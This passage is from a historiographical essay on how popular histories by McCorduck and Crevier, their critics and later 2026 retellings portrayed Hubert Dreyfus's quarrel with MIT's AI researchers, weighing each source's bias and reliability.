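Most of these recollections survive because Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier printed them in popular histories, McCorduck in 1979 and Crevier in 1993. Both admired the field and thought that Dreyfus had partly brought his reception on himself. Their views matter because later writers have mostly reworked what these two published.

### McCorduck's chapter

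In *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck gave Dreyfus a chapter of nearly thirty pages called "L'Affaire Dreyfus". The title is a pun on the scandal over Alfred Dreyfus, the French army officer wrongly convicted of treason in 1894. McCorduck did not see Hubert Dreyfus as a persecuted innocent, though the title hints at one. In her summary on the contents page, she calls him the "bitterest critic" of artificial intelligence, says that a computer "walloped him at chess", and presents him as an example of "the committed mind that finds only what it expects to find".

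The same sentence adds that scientists with the opposite commitment also find what they expect. McCorduck promised her readers "prophecies, insults, and other scientific high jinks", and treated the quarrel as a study of how personal feeling enters science. On this view, both sides behaved badly, but not very seriously. Her arrangement of the book was less even-handed. She put Dreyfus in a part called "Resistance", along with a chapter on other critics in which she calls Mortimer Taube "the first extremist". She put the researchers' work of the following years under "Realizations".

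In the chapter, McCorduck asked a question that was awkward for her friends: if Dreyfus was so wrong, "why haven't the artificial intelligence people made more effort to contradict him?" It was a fair question in 1979. Papert had answered Dreyfus at length, but in a memo still marked as a draft. When Dreyfus expanded his argument into a book in 1972, the field published only a few critical reviews in response.

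McCorduck put much of the blame on Dreyfus's manner. She regretted that his derision was "so provoking that he has estranged anyone he might have enlightened". She accepted that researchers had since moved towards some of his views, but her impression was that they had got there piecemeal, while working on hard problems, and that this progress "owes nothing to Dreyfus". She was judging whether he had persuaded anyone, which is a separate question from whether the MIT group had treated a colleague decently.

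McCorduck's book is still the best single source for what the researchers felt. Within about ten years of the events, she interviewed Minsky, Papert and Weizenbaum at MIT, as well as Simon and Feigenbaum. She also printed her friends' insults, which reflect badly on them, so she wasn't writing only to protect them.

### The memoir and the anniversary edition

In her 2019 memoir, McCorduck was more open about her ties to the people she wrote about. Her husband, the computer scientist Joseph Traub, was a colleague of Newell and Simon in Pittsburgh. Someone at MIT who wished to remain anonymous gave her money for travel and for transcribing tapes. After publication she learned that the donor was Edward Fredkin, who had directed Project MAC in the early 1970s. The three people she thanked for reading the final manuscript were Newell, Simon and Minsky. By her account, they read it only for technical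 content, each complained about different things, and she had to resist writing the book each wanted.

Weizenbaum noticed those three names. On 9 November 1979 he telephoned McCorduck from West Berlin and listed his objections for forty minutes. He said she had misquoted and misunderstood him, and had posed as neutral when she was a partisan. She answered that she had started out neutral but had become excited by the project, and had admitted this in print. Her book had also suggested that Weizenbaum took up moral criticism of AI because his own research had dried up, a theory she supported with a remark someone had made to her in confidence.

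McCorduck describes her dealings with Dreyfus in a chapter called "Dissenters". They met on 26 May 1976 at a panel discussion in Berkeley, nearly three years after she started talking to AI researchers about her book. In her opening remarks she recalled the nineteenth-century doctors and philosophers who had declared that women could never think, and compared them with a philosopher who might now say the same of machines. The audience laughed and Dreyfus was furious. She wrote in her journal that he was vicious and kept denying things he had said. Afterwards all the panellists had a cordial dinner, and he agreed to an interview.

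McCorduck interviewed Dreyfus on 21 July and found him likable but "dreadfully nervous". He was surprised when she asked why he was so angry with AI researchers, and guessed that he might be attacking in them an excessive rationality that he disliked in himself. She wrote in her journal that he could not answer some of her objections and admitted it, with replies such as "Yes, that's weak". Because she was quoting notes from the time, her account is better evidence than most of what people later said about the quarrel. But she does not mention asking how the researchers had treated him at MIT.

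She ends the story by saying that Dreyfus could never bring himself to say "I was wrong", but the journal shows that in 1976 she was astonished at how readily he conceded points in conversation. He may have been more stubborn in public.

McCorduck says that in *Machines Who Think* she treated Dreyfus respectfully but "told the truth, which often made him look foolish". Dreyfus thought the book had wronged him. While preparing the 2004 twenty-fifth anniversary edition, she asked his permission to reuse her quotations from his book. He insisted that she telephone, then refused and said he was seriously considering suing her for defamation. She began to laugh and said she would wait to hear from his lawyer, but she does not say whether he sued.

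The new edition omits those quotations, so the version now most often cited has less of Dreyfus in his own words. Dreyfus kept up the quarrel when McCorduck promoted the new edition on a San Francisco radio programme. He was the first caller, and he gleefully reported that the best car in a recent race for self-driving vehicles had covered 7.4 miles of a 142-mile course; several cars finished the race the following year.

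The only account of these exchanges is McCorduck's, published two years after Dreyfus died. By then she had little good to say of him, calling his contributions to the debate "finally inconsequential" and describing him as on the warpath with a hatchet. She admitted she had not been sure she understood all of his book. The memoir is good evidence that McCorduck and Dreyfus disliked each other's work and kept provoking each other for decades, but it doesn't reliably show who was at fault in the 1960s.

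### Crevier's verdict

Crevier, who wrote *AI* (1993), came to the subject as an engineer. He taught at the University of Quebec's engineering school and was also affiliated with the company Coreco. A short review in Publishers Weekly calls him an entrepreneur in artificial intelligence, notes that he cites Minsky, Simon and Newell, and compares the book to "a sermon preached to believers". Crevier predicted that computers would be able to reason with common sense by about 2020.

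Crevier spent about thirteen pages on the Dreyfus quarrel. He quoted both Dreyfus's and Weizenbaum's recollections of colleagues avoiding Dreyfus at lunch, and later versions of the story appear to go back to those two quotations. McCorduck's chapter, by contrast, is mostly about insults and arguments. Crevier quoted no AI researcher who denied or explained the snub, perhaps because nobody disputed the story or because he did not ask.

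Crevier wrote that time had proved "the accuracy and perceptiveness of some of Dreyfus's comments", and that if Dreyfus had made them less aggressively, researchers might have acted on them much earlier. He thought that by 1993 the field had given up one assumption Dreyfus had attacked, that the mind works by applying formal rules to bits of information. He gave Dreyfus less credit for attacking the idea that the brain is made of on-off switches, because few researchers still believed it by the early 1970s.

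Crevier made this judgement in 1993. Since then, machines have beaten the world chess champion, mainly through fast search. They have also learned to recognise faces, translate and write fluent essays, using neural networks trained on huge numbers of examples instead of hand-written rules.

Crevier believed in the field and did not want it to fail, so his concession that Dreyfus was partly right carries some weight. His claim about tone is weaker. Nobody can know how researchers would have responded to a politer paper, and Papert's memo is evidence that politeness might have changed little. Papert read Dreyfus closely and rejected most of his arguments on technical grounds. Crevier also blames Dreyfus for the delay, although researchers who ignored a sound criticism because it was rude chose to do so.

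### Histories by friends of the field

In his 2003 review of *Machines Who Think*, Mirowski describes how far McCorduck relied on Simon's views, and counts "disdain for philosophers" among the attitudes she shared with Simon. He thinks she did not tell readers how much her friendships had coloured the book. His main complaint is that she left out operations research, the use of mathematics to advise armies and companies on their decisions. He argues that AI split off from operations research in the 1950s, that much of this happened at RAND, and that early AI depended overwhelmingly on military money.

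Mirowski does not apply this to the quarrel at MIT and mentions Dreyfus only in passing. But if he is right, researchers may have been worried about funding as well as offended. A paper comparing AI to alchemy would have worried them more if it carried the name of an institute that military sponsors respected, and Simon's complaint about RAND's name fits this reading. The Defense Department also funded Project MAC. Still, no participant is known to have said that Dreyfus threatened anyone's funding, so the motive is plausible but lacks direct evidence.

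Shunryu Colin Garvey, a scholar of science and technology studies, objected in his introduction to an issue of *Interdisciplinary Science Reviews* on AI's critics that the field's history "has been written primarily by insiders and developers themselves". He listed McCorduck and Crevier among them. In his view, these writers tell a story of steady triumph in which only two critics matter, Dreyfus and the philosopher John Searle, who joined the field's opponents in 1980.

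Garvey overstates the case against McCorduck. She was a writer, not a developer, and she discussed both Taube and Weizenbaum, although she called one an extremist and questioned the other's motives. Garvey is not neutral either, since he says the pioneers were "defrauding everyone" with exaggerated claims. But he is right that Dreyfus had predecessors. Taube, who directed research divisions at the Library of Congress, likened AI to astrology in 1961, and the mathematician Richard Bellman criticised the field from inside the technical community in 1958.

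Mirowski and Garvey criticise what McCorduck and Crevier emphasise and omit, but neither accuses them of inventing anything about MIT. A historian who sympathised with the AI researchers would be more likely to play down their bad behaviour than to exaggerate it, so McCorduck's and Crevier's histories are more trustworthy where they embarrass the researchers than where they explain why Dreyfus deserved his treatment.

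### The persecuted prophet of 2026

By 2026 the story was circulating with a different hero. Stager and Martinez, who write about computing in education, described the revival in an article on 8 June that year. They had found the story on social media, in faculty meetings and in newsletters for people sceptical of educational technology. They sum up its moral as "He saw it sixty years ago, spoke out, and was punished for his prophecy." They don't quote any of the retellings, so this is an opponent's summary.

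The story as they tell it overstates how alone Dreyfus was and how much he suffered. Taube and Bellman had spoken out before him. MIT gave him tenure, whatever the reason for the delay, and he went on to a long career at Berkeley. In the mid-1980s the head of the New York Public Library gave a party for him at the library, and McCorduck was surprised to be invited. Dreyfus may well have been unwelcome among the AI researchers at MIT, but nobody has shown that the quarrel damaged his career.

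Stager and Martinez wrote mainly to defend Papert, whom they call "our friend, colleague, mentor" in *Why is a 60-year-old AI argument going viral?*, a newsletter announcing the article. The newsletter is less precise than the article about the snub. The people who refused to eat with Dreyfus are researchers at the AI lab in the article but "his colleagues at MIT" in the newsletter, which would include the philosophers. Both attribute the story to "legend", although Crevier had named two witnesses.

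Stager and Martinez base their defence mainly on a distinction that Papert drew in his memo. Some limits on computers are absolute, because mathematicians have proved that no procedure can solve certain problems, while others reflect only what people do not yet know how to program. They argue that Dreyfus kept mistaking the second kind for the first, and they point to chess, translation and face recognition as tasks that machines have since mastered. This is a strong reply to anyone who uses the RAND paper to set limits on computers today, but it is weaker against Dreyfus's narrower claim that explicit rules were the wrong method, since much of that progress came from systems that learn from examples. Stager and Martinez also accept that he was right about how hard it is to put practical know-how into rules.

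Stager and Martinez are less convincing on Papert's conduct. They praise him for speaking "clearly and courageously against injustice" and suggest he may have risked more by writing the memo than Dreyfus lost in lunch companions. They offer no evidence that Papert risked anything. He helped lead one of the best-funded AI groups in the world, and he was attacking a critic whom many of his colleagues already disliked. They also leave out the chess match and the remark about "cowardice", so a reader who knew only their article would think Papert had been sharp but had kept to the arguments.

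Those who admire Dreyfus as a prophet and those who defend Papert both mistakenly write as if settling who was right about computers would also settle who behaved badly. Dreyfus could have been wrong about chess and still have deserved civil treatment, or right about symbolic AI and still have been unfair to Simon.

Other retellings that summer got simple facts wrong. In *A bit more re John McCarthy*, a message to an internet history mailing list, Fidelman (2026) recalled a note from the MIT AI Lab with the line "Neither can Dreyfus", and believed that Minsky had written it. He was evidently misremembering a heading in Papert's memo. Fidelman was replying to Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, who had passed on a summary of Mac Hack's history by Google's AI model Gemini. That summary contains the same overstatement as the CASTAC blog, that Dreyfus had said no computer could ever beat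 even a child at chess.
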